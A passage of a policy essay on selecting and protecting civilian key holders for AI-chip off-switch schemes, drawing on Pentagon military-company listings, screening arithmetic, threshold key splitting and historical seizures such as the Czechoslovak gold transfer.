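The United States has put pressure on UN staff too. In January 1953, at the height of the campaign against suspected communists, President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of Americans working for the UN. The UN had already dismissed several who refused to answer American investigators' questions. The loyalty checks continued in some form until the 1980s.

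Chinese staff may face particular pressure from the Chinese state. Carlsson writes that the intelligence law applies to Chinese citizens abroad, and that the authorities can put pressure on people of any citizenship through relatives or property in China. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government agency, has warned that China's laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies in China to help its intelligence services. Excluding Chinese citizens from a key holder's staff would still be a mistake, because it would be unfair to people who had done nothing wrong and would give China no reason to trust the key holder.

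It would be better if no government had power over more than one of the people who decide. Suppose a panel of five signs if three members agree, and the danger is serious enough that each member would independently refuse with probability 0.8. The panel would then sign by mistake about 6% of the time. This would rise to 18% if a government forced one member to vote for signing, and to 49% if it forced two. The members should therefore come from five countries, with no two in the same military alliance. Each would also have to give up any post in a national government, which Meng never did.

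## Whether the absence of military ties can be verified

Every definition of affiliation depends on somebody being able to find out what ties a candidate has. No document proves that a candidate has no military ties, although one genuine contract with a navy proves that it has one. A search that finds nothing only makes a tie less likely, and how much less depends on how good the search was.

The US Defense Department looks for military ties when it compiles its list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H. Even though the department has ample money and its own intelligence agencies, several companies have forced it to defend its evidence in court.

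### What the list records

In June 2026, the Pentagon added 65 companies to its list of Chinese military companies and removed ten, bringing the total to 188 entities, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a short justification for each company, often a sentence or two, that names a Chinese agency and a clause of the law but cites no evidence.

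Some of these justifications would apply to many companies. The only justification given for Autel Robotics, a drone maker, is that it knowingly received state help through its designation as a "Little Giant". The Chinese government gives this title to promising specialised firms, and more than 10,000 have it.

A company's absence from the War Department's list of Chinese military companies is very weak evidence that it has no military ties, because the list leaves out companies that don't operate in the United States. Jamison (2026), in *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, also points out that a company can come off the list because it changed its name or left the American market, without any finding that it lacks military ties.

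Listed companies can ask the Pentagon to reconsider by arguing that they don't meet the criteria, according to the FDA Law Blog's *WuXi AppTec's 1260H Listing Brings the BIOSECURE Act Back to Center Stage* (2026). In doing so, they have to argue to the department that listed them that they lack the military ties it alleged.

### The case against WuXi AppTec

WuXi AppTec, a Shanghai company, tests and manufactures drugs for pharmaceutical firms. American clients provided 72% of its revenue in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *US DOD Removes WuXi AppTec From 'Chinese Military Company' List*.

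WuXi spent almost two years trying to persuade the Pentagon that it had no military ties. It briefed officials in August 2024, answered their questions in writing, and stayed off the January 2025 list. It met officials again in November 2025, unaware that the deputy secretary of defense had told Congress a month earlier that the company belonged on the list. In February 2026 the Pentagon released a new list that included WuXi, then withdrew it about an hour later. The Washington Times (2026) counted 154 companies and subsidiaries on the withdrawn version.

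The June 2026 list named WuXi again and gave the same one-sentence justification as in February. It described the company as indirectly owned by SASAC, the agency that supervises state-owned companies, and indirectly affiliated with the defence-industry regulator SASTIND and the People's Liberation Army. WuXi sued three days later, and saw parts of the internal report supporting the justification only after suing. On 7 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia examined all three grounds and blocked the listing.

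The Pentagon's claim of ownership came from a misread number. Its report stated that AVIC, a state-owned aircraft manufacturer, held 5.32% of WuXi through an investment fund. According to the web pages the report cited, WuXi's shares made up 5.32% of the *fund*. The judge called the Pentagon's reading "flat-out wrong". WuXi calculated that the fund's holding had been worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001% of the company. A real 5.32% stake would have cost more than 40 times the fund's total assets.

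To show that WuXi was affiliated with SASTIND, the Pentagon relied on five sets of drug studies. It reported that WuXi had conducted them in partnership with universities that SASTIND supervises, and that China's science ministry had given WuXi its approval. The only source was a table of ministry approvals from October 2022. Most of the applicants in the table were global drug companies, the studies took place at university hospitals, and WuXi or a subsidiary appeared only as a "third-party laboratory". The table also listed the University of Michigan as the applicant for a study at a Peking University hospital, and the judge remarked that the Pentagon's logic would make Michigan a Chinese military company too.

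WuXi's link to the Chinese army was another entry in the same table. Novo Nordisk, a Danish drug company, had applied to run a study at the PLA General Hospital, and a WuXi subsidiary was one of the study's three outside laboratories.

None of this established that WuXi has no military ties, and the judge did not say it did. The preliminary ruling left open whether a $200,000 holding could count as ownership and whether laboratory work could count as a close association, because the Pentagon had never considered either question. The Pentagon could also list WuXi again if it described the evidence accurately.

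The Pentagon took WuXi AppTec off its military company list on 9 November. Zhang (2026), in *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order*, quotes the official notice, which made the removal "without prejudice to relisting". After more than two years of meetings and a successful lawsuit, WuXi had shown only that the Pentagon hadn't made its case.

By then the label had driven customers away. They began to pause or cancel work within weeks, and the judge doubted that those who had moved to competitors would return. WuXi may still face restrictions, because a 2025 law on biotechnology lets officials restrict companies that aren't on the Pentagon's list, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The firm expects the first decisions by 18 December 2026.

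### Xiaomi and Luokung, Hesai and DJI

The Pentagon had lost in a similar way in 2021, under the older 1998 law. It misquoted that law in its two-page case against the phone maker Xiaomi. The case relied on Xiaomi's plans to invest in 5G and AI, and on an award to its chief executive as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". More than 500 entrepreneurs had received that award since 2004, including the makers of an infant formula and a well-known chili sauce. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the listing in March. In May the same judge blocked the listing of Luokung, a mapping company.

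The Xiaomi ruling went further than the later one on WuXi. The judge concluded, on the evidence available, that Xiaomi was not affiliated with any of the Chinese organizations named in the law. The judge could conclude this because the ruling defined affiliation as effective control or common ownership, and two of Xiaomi's founders held three quarters of the votes, so nobody else could control the company, at least on paper. A company can have any number of close informal associations at once, however, and no fact about its shareholders would rule one out.

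So absence is easiest to prove under the loose definition of affiliation, which protects a key the least.

The Pentagon did better at first against Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and the drone maker DJI. A district judge upheld both listings in 2025. Hesai appealed at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025), and DJI also appealed. In August 2026 an appeals court reversed the Hesai ruling and part of the DJI ruling, but this did not remove either company from the list.

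One issue in DJI's case was whether the company knowingly received help through China's military planning apparatus. The public evidence was a news article reporting that a state planning commission had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and that such centres receive tax breaks and subsidies of up to 15 million yuan (about $2 million). DJI's lawyers replied that it had never received anything through the title. Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote for the court that the article was sufficient and that the lawyers' denial could not rebut it.

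DJI also complained that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which it said held the same title, were not on the list. The judges said the Pentagon doesn't have to investigate every similar company before it lists one. But they sent back the finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, because the Pentagon had blacked out all of its reasons.

The public evidence against DJI was not much more extensive than the evidence against WuXi. The main difference was that the Pentagon had understood DJI's article more or less correctly.

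Hesai won on procedure. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. DOD*, held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it reply before making a final decision. The court left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the procedure. DJI had also complained that it received no warning, but lost because its lawyers relied on a different legal theory.

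The reasons for these listings also kept changing. The Pentagon withdrew its original case against Hesai in October 2024, during the lawsuit, and immediately listed the company again with new evidence. The June 2026 list contained new reasons for DJI. A company can refute each accusation and still face another, as one would expect when nobody can prove that a company has no military ties at all.

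### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Under Section 1260H, the Defense Department decides which companies to list, and courts reviewing its decision require only "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. This is a lower standard than "more likely than not", so a judge can uphold a listing they think is mistaken. WuXi won its case even though this standard heavily favours the government.

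Selectors of a key holder should put the burden of proof on the candidate, because nobody has a right to hold a key to the world's AI chips and selectors who still have a serious doubt about one candidate can choose another. The U.S. government, by contrast, ought to have to justify putting a company on the Pentagon's list, because a listing harms the company's existing business. A public rejection could harm an innocent candidate in much the same way that the list harmed WuXi, so selectors should keep rejections confidential.

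Candidates should still see the unclassified evidence, mainly because they will notice mistakes. WuXi could have told the Pentagon that it had confused a share of a fund with a share of the company. In the Hesai case, the Pentagon objected that a warning gives companies time to hide their ties, for example by moving assets into new companies. The judges gave this argument little weight because Hesai already knew it was under scrutiny. A body applying to hold a key would also expect scrutiny and could have rearranged its affairs before applying, so selectors should ask about past years as well as the present.

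The selectors also need somebody outside the investigation to read the cited sources. A careful second reader could probably have found all the errors about WuXi in an afternoon.

### Disclosure and audit

Selectors can require a candidate to disclose its accounts, donors, contracts, suppliers and staff, and can send auditors to check. This works best where auditors can list every possible answer. If they trace 97% of a budget to civilian sources, for example, militaries can be providing at most 3%. A candidate can likewise name everyone who can enter the room where it signs. The middle definition of affiliation depends mostly on control, budget shares and access to the key, so it is easier to verify than the strict one.

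The donors themselves may be fronts. From 1950 the CIA secretly financed the Congress for Cultural Freedom, a Paris-based organization of anti-communist writers and scholars. Much of the money arrived through American foundations, so an auditor would have seen charitable grants. In 1964 Congressman Wright Patman, who was investigating tax-exempt foundations, revealed that a New York fund had passed on CIA money and named eight smaller funds that had supplied it. Journalists investigated further, and by 1967 the CIA's funding of the Congress for Cultural Freedom was public. Patman succeeded because he looked at where the donors got their money, and a key holder's auditors would have to do the same.

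Individuals are harder to check than accounts. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994. An international selection panel would have far weaker powers over candidates than the CIA had over Ames.

### The bar on insiders in the internet's key ceremony

The internet already has a system that excludes key holders because of their affiliations. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a master key protects its top level against forgery. ICANN, the non-profit organization that coordinates the system, keeps the key in secure equipment at two American sites and uses it at ceremonies about four times a year. ICANN's staff can't do this alone, because volunteers from around the world control access to the smart cards that activate the equipment,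 and at least three of the seven volunteers assigned to a site have to take part.

When ICANN set up the ceremonies in 2010, it barred volunteers affiliated with ICANN itself, Verisign or the US Department of Commerce, the three organizations that then managed the top level. This rule is easy to check because each organization can look up who works for it. ICANN also publishes the volunteers' names and broadcasts the ceremonies, so anyone who knows of a tie can report it.

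The rule is meant to let outsiders watch the insiders, not to exclude people with military or intelligence ties, so a volunteer who worked for a defence contractor could satisfy it. But a chip treaty could adapt the method by naming every defence ministry, armed force and intelligence service of its members and requiring each to declare in writing any tie to a candidate. An intelligence service with a secret tie would lie, but a defence ministry that had merely paid for some research would have little reason to lie, and such ordinary ties are probably much more common.

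### Public trackers

Researchers can also look for military ties without the candidate's help. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank in Canberra, launched its China Defence Universities Tracker in 2019. It covers more than 150 institutions, including about 100 civilian universities. The institute's researchers used public sources to find each institution's defence laboratories, security licences and agreements with defence-industry agencies, and then rated each institution from low to very high risk.

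The low-risk group includes East China Normal University, despite its AI contracts with the PLA. A low rating did not rule out military ties, and the contracts may be newer than the rating, but selectors who treated a low rating as clearance would have accepted a military supplier.

Searches of public records also favour candidates from secretive countries. The US government publishes its grants and contracts in a searchable database, where anyone can find the Pentagon's payments to universities. China has made its records harder for foreigners to reach, and in 2023 its main academic database cut off overseas access to part of its collection. An institute in a secretive country will therefore appear to have fewer military ties than a similar American one. Finding no ties should count in a candidate's favour only if a tie would probably have left a public trace.

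ASPI itself has a military tie, since Australia's defence department is one of its largest funders. Its findings may still be correct, and anyone who reads Chinese can check much of the evidence. But ASPI would count as military-affiliated under the strict definition, and China would be unlikely to accept it as a neutral judge.

### Letting rival states strike candidates

Rival states could each remove names from a list of candidate key holders. Under the UN trade law commission's arbitration rules, the authority that appoints an arbitrator can send both sides the same list of at least three names. Each side deletes the names it objects to and ranks the rest. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a state refuse an inspector by objecting within 30 days.

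A state doesn't have to explain a strike, so an intelligence service that knows of a hidden tie can act on it without revealing its source. A strike can also be based on suspicions that would never convince a court, such as those that kept the Soviet Union and China from buying Crypto AG's machines.

If $s$ states have $k$ strikes each and there are $r$ places to fill, the list needs at least

$$sk + r$$

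names to be sure that enough survive. Five states with two strikes each would need 11 candidates for a single place. That may be more than the number of international bodies in the world that could protect a signing key from a hostile government, so each state might get only one strike, or the treaty might have to create new bodies.

States would also strike candidates for bad reasons. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who the agency said made up about a third of its most experienced group for Iran. A state that wanted a weak key holder could likewise strike the most competent candidates. A state that had secretly recruited several candidates could strike the others and keep its own. Strikes therefore work best when the states are real rivals with good intelligence services and each has only a few strikes.

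### Whether legal independence predicts actual independence

Selectors can be much more certain about a candidate's legal protections than about its hidden ties, because they can read in its public charter who appoints its head, how long the term lasts, and who can dismiss the head or cut the budget. This certainty would help a great deal if legally independent bodies were also independent in practice.

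In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop compared regulatory agencies' independence in law with their independence in practice. They used the agencies' statutes to measure the first. The second is hard to observe, so they looked for signs of political influence over who ran each agency. They found that agencies with more independence in law also tended to have more in practice, contrary to a common view among scholars that the law made little difference.

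Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik's *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (2016) covers more than 700 senior appointments in 16 West European countries. It found that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency had more legal independence. A plausible explanation is that politicians take more care to appoint an ally when they can't give the agency orders later.

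The two findings are compatible, because legal independence may both protect the head of an agency from pressure after the appointment and make the appointment more valuable to outsiders. A strong charter for a key holder would therefore give a military more reason to influence the selection.

Selectors can apparently learn less from a charter in countries where governments often ignore the law, judging by research on central banks. In a 1992 article, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries with inflation. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where inflation was more closely related to how often central bank governors were replaced.

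All three studies concern politicians, whose influence is fairly visible, and none measures secret influence by an army or an intelligence service. The studies support treating a good charter as evidence in a candidate's favour, but the selectors would still have to look for ties.

### How much screening achieves

Suppose 70% of the candidates have military or intelligence ties, and the screening catches 80% of them and wrongly rejects 10% of the others. These rates are made up, since nobody knows the real ones. The real rates can't be estimated from the lawsuits over the Pentagon's list either, because the companies that sue are probably the ones with the best cases.

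Out of 1,000 candidates, 700 have ties and 140 of them pass. The other 300 have no ties and 270 of them pass. So 140 of the 410 that pass, or about 34%, still have ties. In general, if a share $r$ of candidates have ties, the screening catches a share $d$ of those and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the rest, the share with ties among those that pass is

$$\frac{r(1-d)}{r(1-d)+(1-r)(1-f)}.$$

The following changes would affect the result by very different amounts:

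| Change to the example | Share of passed candidates with ties |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| No wrongful rejections | 32% |
| Screening catches 90% of ties | 21% |
| Screening catches 95% of ties but wrongly rejects 40% of the rest | 16% |
| A second, independent screening of the same quality | 10% |
| Only 20% of candidates have ties to begin with | 5% |

Wrongful rejections barely affect the result, so there is a case for rejecting candidates on doubt alone. The harsh screening in the fourth row turns away 120 of the 300 innocent candidates and still roughly halves the danger. A second screening helps even more, but only if it is independent of the first. Two teams that search the same databases will miss many of the same ties. Letting a rival state strike candidates from the list comes closer to an independent screening, because its intelligence service has different sources.

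The starting pool of candidates matters most in this example. Selectors would do better to look in fields with few military connections than to keep improving their checks on a pool where most people have such connections. However, they would lose some of the expertise found in weapons laboratories.

Buterin's condition requires only one of the three key holders to be non-military, but selectors could also screen all three in this way. The condition would then fail only if all three had hidden ties. If hidden ties occurred independently, the chance of that would be $0.34^3$, or about 4%.

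Independence is a poor assumption here, because an intelligence service that wanted to keep the chips running would have reason to target all three bodies. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one service has reached all three despite the screening, perhaps through a company that supplies their signing equipment. The chance that all three have ties is then between 20% and 23%, depending on whether the 34% figure already includes such cases.

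Better background checks on each body would reduce the 4% but might barely change the 20%. That larger risk would fall only if the three bodies differed, for example by having separate equipment suppliers, auditors and host countries, because a service would then need three successful operations instead of one.

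## Keeping a key holder non-military after appointment

A body with no military ties when it receives its key may acquire some later. If the chance of this were 3% a year, for example, it would be about 14% over five years and 26% over ten. Careful screening of candidates does not prevent this, and the design of the chips can make it hard to replace a body that no longer qualifies.

### How a key holder becomes military

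Military funding and tasks usually come gradually, as they did when the European Space Agency took on defence programmes without changing its charter. A key holder short of funds might accept one defence contract, hire people to carry it out, and depend on its renewal a few years later. A change of law can give the key holder a military role without any decision on its part. For example, the host country could require every organization on its territory to support its armed forces. Both routes tend to leave public evidence, and outsiders often have months to react.

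Emergency powers work much faster. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister invoked the rarely used Goods Availability Act over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. The minister could then block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a Dutch and European enterprise, according to the government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). For a year, the company also needed approval to relocate operations, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions, Evertiq's *Nexperia CEO suspended after Dutch intervention* (2025) reports. Nexperia could go to court, but this would not suspend the order, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Dutch government uses rare emergency powers to intervene in Chinese-owned Nexperia* (2025).

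The Dutch government cited bad management and the risk to chip supplies, so this was not a military takeover. But a minister could use a similar order to reverse a key holder's decision to stop signing and to forbid the key holder from moving its equipment abroad.

A government can also pressure a key holder's staff, even when they are in another country. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. One judge described losing accounts with American companies and the use of credit cards.

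Seizing the key is the most direct way for a military to take control, because it bypasses the organization. If soldiers take over the signing equipment, they can produce signatures while the key holder still formally meets the non-military condition, since its charter, budget and board may all remain civilian.

### Keys that nobody can change

Replacing a key holder means making the chips accept a different key. In Petrie's off-switch design, this is impossible for chips already made because the public keys are part of the circuit. An attacker therefore cannot install a friendly key holder, but a treaty organization also cannot remove a hostile one.

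New chips could carry a new holder's key, but existing locked chips would still need the disqualified holder's signature. Like chips made before the lock was introduced, they would remain a large part of the world's compute for years.

That holder could also destroy its key. Petrie warns that chips would stop permanently if an attacker destroyed every key that can authorize them, and under a 3-of-3 rule losing one key would have the same effect. The suggested protection is several encrypted backups in different places. The backups make losing the key less likely but give a thief more places to steal it from.

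### An authority above the key holders

Designers can make key holders replaceable without changing the chip by also storing on it the public key of an authority that certifies them. The authority would sign a certificate such as "until 1 March, the third seat belongs to the holder of this public key". The chip would check the certificate first, and then check the weekly signature against the key named in it. To replace a holder, the authority would issue a new certificate.

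*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes a design with such an authority, although it does not use the term. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) contains the regulator's public key, and the chip accepts only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. The manufacturer could therefore replace the regulator by issuing an update. The paper recommends keeping manufacturers out of licensing decisions because of their conflicts of interest, yet this design lets them change who makes those decisions. A government could order a manufacturer in its territory to sign such an update.

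Chandra and colleagues write that whoever holds the signing key that the chip trusts "is the governance authority". Once the chips rely on certificates, that authority is the certifier, who could appoint three obedient key holders and run every chip without anyone else's consent. The certifier's military ties therefore matter more than those of any single key holder, and the ties of any body that can replace the certifier matter more still. This chain of authority has to end with a key that nobody can replace, which brings back the problem of Petrie's design.

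A group of rivals could share final authority. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a change to the chips' rules needs the signatures of all the "approvers", likely to be major states or groups of states, whose keys go into the device during assembly. Nearly all of these states have armies, so the final authority would be military-affiliated by any definition, and the protection would come from disagreements among the approvers.

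A new certificate also has to reach the chips. A data centre owner who preferred the old key holder could choose not to install an update that removed that holder. Aarne and Petrie deal with this by making updates expire, for example after three months, after which the device locks down. If certificates expired in the same way, their lifetime would limit how long a disqualified holder kept its power.

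### The removal dilemma

Buterin's proposal does not mention replacing a key holder. Under the 3-of-3 rule, removing one without naming a successor leaves only two of the three required signatures, so all the chips stop when the current authorization expires. The other members would be tempted to tolerate a captured holder, since the alternative is to switch off their own AI.

Giving somebody the power to name a successor creates a different risk. Suppose holders A and B can together dismiss C and appoint its replacement. If C refuses to sign because it sees a danger, A and B can replace it with a body that will sign. The chips still require three signatures, but A and B can always obtain the third, so in practice they control the chips alone.

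President Nixon used the power of dismissal in this way on 20 October 1973 to remove Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused to dismiss Cox and resigned, and the deputy attorney general also refused and left. The next official in line carried out the order that evening. The public reaction was so strong that a new prosecutor took over within two weeks, but that long without an independent key holder could be enough time to restart every chip in the world.

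Requiring C's consent to its own removal would prevent this, but a captured C would never consent. A charter could instead forbid anyone to replace a holder while it is refusing to sign. This would protect a conscientious holder, but also a hostile government that has captured a holder to keep the chips off. The ban still suits the condition better than free replacement does, because the condition is meant to stop militaries from overriding a civilian refusal. But governments would probably demand a time limit on the ban, and any limit shorter than the one to two years of a soft pause would let them wait out a genuine refusal.

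### Four remedies

A reserve key holder, named in advance, would prevent a fight over the succession during a crisis. Its public key could go into the chips at the factory, so it could replace C without a certifying authority even though the chips' keys are fixed. It is harder to decide when the chips should accept its signature. If they always accept it in place of C's, A and B can turn to whichever of C and the reserve is more compliant. If the reserve takes over after C has been silent for eight weeks, no pause that C starts can last longer than that.

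Letting C activate the reserve itself, by publishing a signed resignation when it expects to lose control of its key, would be safer. Chip owners could keep the resignation from reaching their chips, so A and B would also have to name the reserve in the weekly message they sign. This remedy works as long as at least one of them refuses to sign any message also signed with C's captured key.

Splitting C's key across countries deals with both replacement and seizure. Five offices in five countries could each hold a piece of the key, so that any three can produce a signature together without assembling the key. The chips receive only an ordinary signature that matches C's public key. The offices can also change the pieces without changing the key.

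A toy version, in which two of three pieces are enough, shows how. Let the secret be 7, and hide it as the point where the line $f(x)=7+3x$ meets the vertical axis. The three offices receive $f(1)=10$, $f(2)=13$ and $f(3)=16$. Any two of them can work out the line and find the 7. To expel the third office, the other two add $2x$ to the line, which changes their pieces to 12 and 17. These lie on $7+5x$, so the secret is still 7. But anyone who combines the expelled office's 16 with the first office's new 12 gets a line that meets the axis at 10, which is wrong. A replacement office could receive $7+5\times4=27$. (Real systems apply the same idea to remainders after division by a very large number, and can hand out new pieces without revealing the secret to anyone.)

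This works even when the public key is fixed in the circuit, because the people who control a key can change while the public key stays the same. But the remaining offices have to delete their old pieces. Otherwise, the expelled office's 16 and the first office's old 10 still give 7, a key the chips will accept for as long as they run. In the five-office version, C can recover from losing one or two offices, but a captor who has ever had three pieces from the same set can sign permanently. C therefore has to generate its key in pieces from the start, because anyone who obtained a complete copy could sign without collecting the pieces.

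Requalification, such as a yearly audit of C's money, staff and contracts, would mainly catch slow changes and would miss a seizure between audits. The auditors or their governments might also fail to agree. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, and by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear new appeals. If C's certificate lapsed whenever the auditors or governments disagreed, one state could halt the world's chips by refusing to agree. C should therefore stay in place until a successor is ready, even though this would also keep a captured C in place longer.

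If C could be removed only when rival states agreed, it would be hard to dismiss on a pretext. But a state that had captured C could block its removal unless the rules took away that state's vote. The UN Charter has a similar rule, requiring a Security Council member to abstain from certain votes on a dispute to which it is a party, but the Council has largely ignored it for decades. The chip scheme could do better by enforcing the rule in hardware. Each certificate would name C's host country, and the chips would accept a replacement signed by all the rivals except that one. This would work against a host that seized C openly, but not against a foreign state that secretly controlled C's staff.

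The split key is the most useful of the four because it works without anyone first deciding who is to blame. The others mostly help with slower changes, when there is time to argue.

### Seven days after a seizure

Suppose C's host government places it under defence orders on day 0, and the last authorization expires on day 7. What happens next depends on whether C can still refuse to sign.

| Day | C can refuse | The captor can sign |
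|---|---|---|
| 0 | The host takes over C's headquarters but finds only one piece of the key | The host takes over the headquarters and the whole key |
| 1–6 | C's foreign offices announce the seizure and withhold their signature | The host forbids the staff to tell anyone |
| 7 | Every locked chip stops, including the host's | C's signature arrives on time, and the chips keep running if A and B also sign |
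| 12 | The chips are still off | The defence orders become public |
| 14 | The chips stay off until C's offices agree to sign | A and B have to decide whether to sign alongside a captured key |

Day 12 comes from the Nexperia case. The Dutch ministry announced its order late on Sunday 12 October (Corder, 2025, *Dutch government intervenes in Chinese-owned Nexperia over 'serious governance shortcomings'*). The minister had made the order 12 days earlier. With the same delay, a captor could supply a full week's authorization before A and B learned that anything was wrong.

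If C can refuse to sign, holding its staff would not keep the host's AI running. The host's chips would stop with everyone else's, and its losses would grow each week. The host may still threaten the staff it holds, or their families. C's offices could end the threats by destroying their pieces of the key, but then no chip that needs C's signature would ever run again. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could revert to a restrictive "baseline ruleset" when their permission expires, which would still allow small computations. This would reduce the damage, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

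The ability to refuse does not protect against a host that wants the chips off, perhaps because it has unlocked chips of its own. The host only has to keep C's staff away from the equipment for seven days. In this case the split key helps by letting signing continue, because any three foreign offices can still sign.

The Nazi seizure of Czechoslovak gold shows how quickly a captor can take an asset when it can authorise the transfer. German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Czechoslovakia's central bank kept some of its gold in London, in an account of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution in Basel that serves central banks. According to *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* (Michálek, 2017), the central bank ordered the transfer of gold to the German Reichsbank on 18 March, three days after the occupation. City AM's *The wartime story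 of the Old Lady and the Nazi gold* reports that the Bank of England carried out the transfer on 21 March, six days after the occupation.

The BIS acknowledges in its own history that the Czechoslovak bank issued the order under duress, but says this emerged only later. But everybody knew that German troops were in Prague. The order came from the right institution, and the banks acted on it. A chip would do the same, since it can check whether a signature is valid but not whether the signer was coerced. A and B would therefore need a standing rule to stop signing once C's host had taken control of C, and C's foreign offices or staff would need a way to warn them.

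A captor could also sign authorizations years in advance. Ten years of weekly authorizations take only about 520 signatures, so an hour with C's key might be enough, and those signatures would remain valid after the captor gave the building back. A and B would still have to sign for each of those weeks. For a related problem, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping an approver's secret key inside a secure processor that puts a serial number or time stamp on everything it signs. This would be a partial solution here, because such a device could be limited to signing no more than one week ahead. To sign further ahead, the captor would have to break into the device or falsify its clock.

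### What immunities protect

A treaty between C and its host country could make the seizure illegal. The UN's 1946 convention on privileges and immunities, for instance, makes UN premises inviolable and bars governments from searching, requisitioning or confiscating UN property. It also gives staff immunity for their official work. A key holder with the same status would be exempt from an ordinary emergency law such as the one the Dutch used, and could challenge any attempt to apply it.

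A headquarters agreement can restrain even a powerful host that respects its courts. In 1987 the US Congress passed a law to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer mission to the UN in New York. In 1988 a federal judge ruled that the law did not override the UN headquarters agreement, and the government did not appeal. But later that year the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the organization's leader, and the General Assembly had to move its debate to Geneva. A key holder whose staff could not get visas would face a similar problem, and could not always move in time.

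The BIS's strong immunities ended up helping the captor in 1939. Its charter protected its assets from seizure and similar measures in peace and in war. Hansard (1939) records that when a member of Parliament asked in May what law governed the bank and what the government would do about the gold, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Simon, pointed to the BIS's founding convention and charter. Simon later told Parliament that the international agreements on the BIS did not allow the government to stop the Bank of England from carrying out the BIS's instructions. Czechoslovakia did not recover its gold until 1982. A key holder's immunities should therefore not oblige anybody to honour a signature made under duress.

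The BIS also declared its neutrality in December 1939 and ruled out operations that would benefit one side in the war at the other's expense. C could hardly make the same promise, because in a war between two countries that both used AI, signing would favour the one with more chips and refusing would favour the one with fewer.

Location gives some protection even if the host breaks its word. Between June 1938 and June 1940, the BIS shipped more than 140 tonnes of gold from Europe to New York, mostly for European central banks. C would be wise to place the pieces of its key abroad before a crisis, since an order like the one against Nexperia would then forbid the move.

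### Sanctions against a great power

A great power that broke a host-state agreement would have little to fear from international courts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully in supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Economic sanctions can be expensive for the country they target. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine.

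Economic pressure helped to reverse the order against Nexperia. China restricted exports from the company's Chinese factories, which threatened supplies to European industry. The Dutch suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after making it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive step after talks in which China had shown goodwill over chip supplies. In this case a great power was pressing a much smaller country, and a small country would have less success using the same tactic against a great power. This is an argument against placing C's headquarters in a great power, although a small host is easier to intimidate or invade.

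The chip scheme contains a sanction that no state can veto. If either A or B refuses to sign, the captor's locked chips stop within a week, which would badly hurt a country that relies heavily on AI. It would badly hurt everyone else too, so the threat is hard to believe if the captor only wants the chips to keep running. The threat also fails if A and B are both tied to the captor's allies, or if the captor has enough unlocked chips. C's independence would therefore depend on at least one of the other key holders being close to a rival of C's host and willing to switch off its own side's AI to defend a civilian body.
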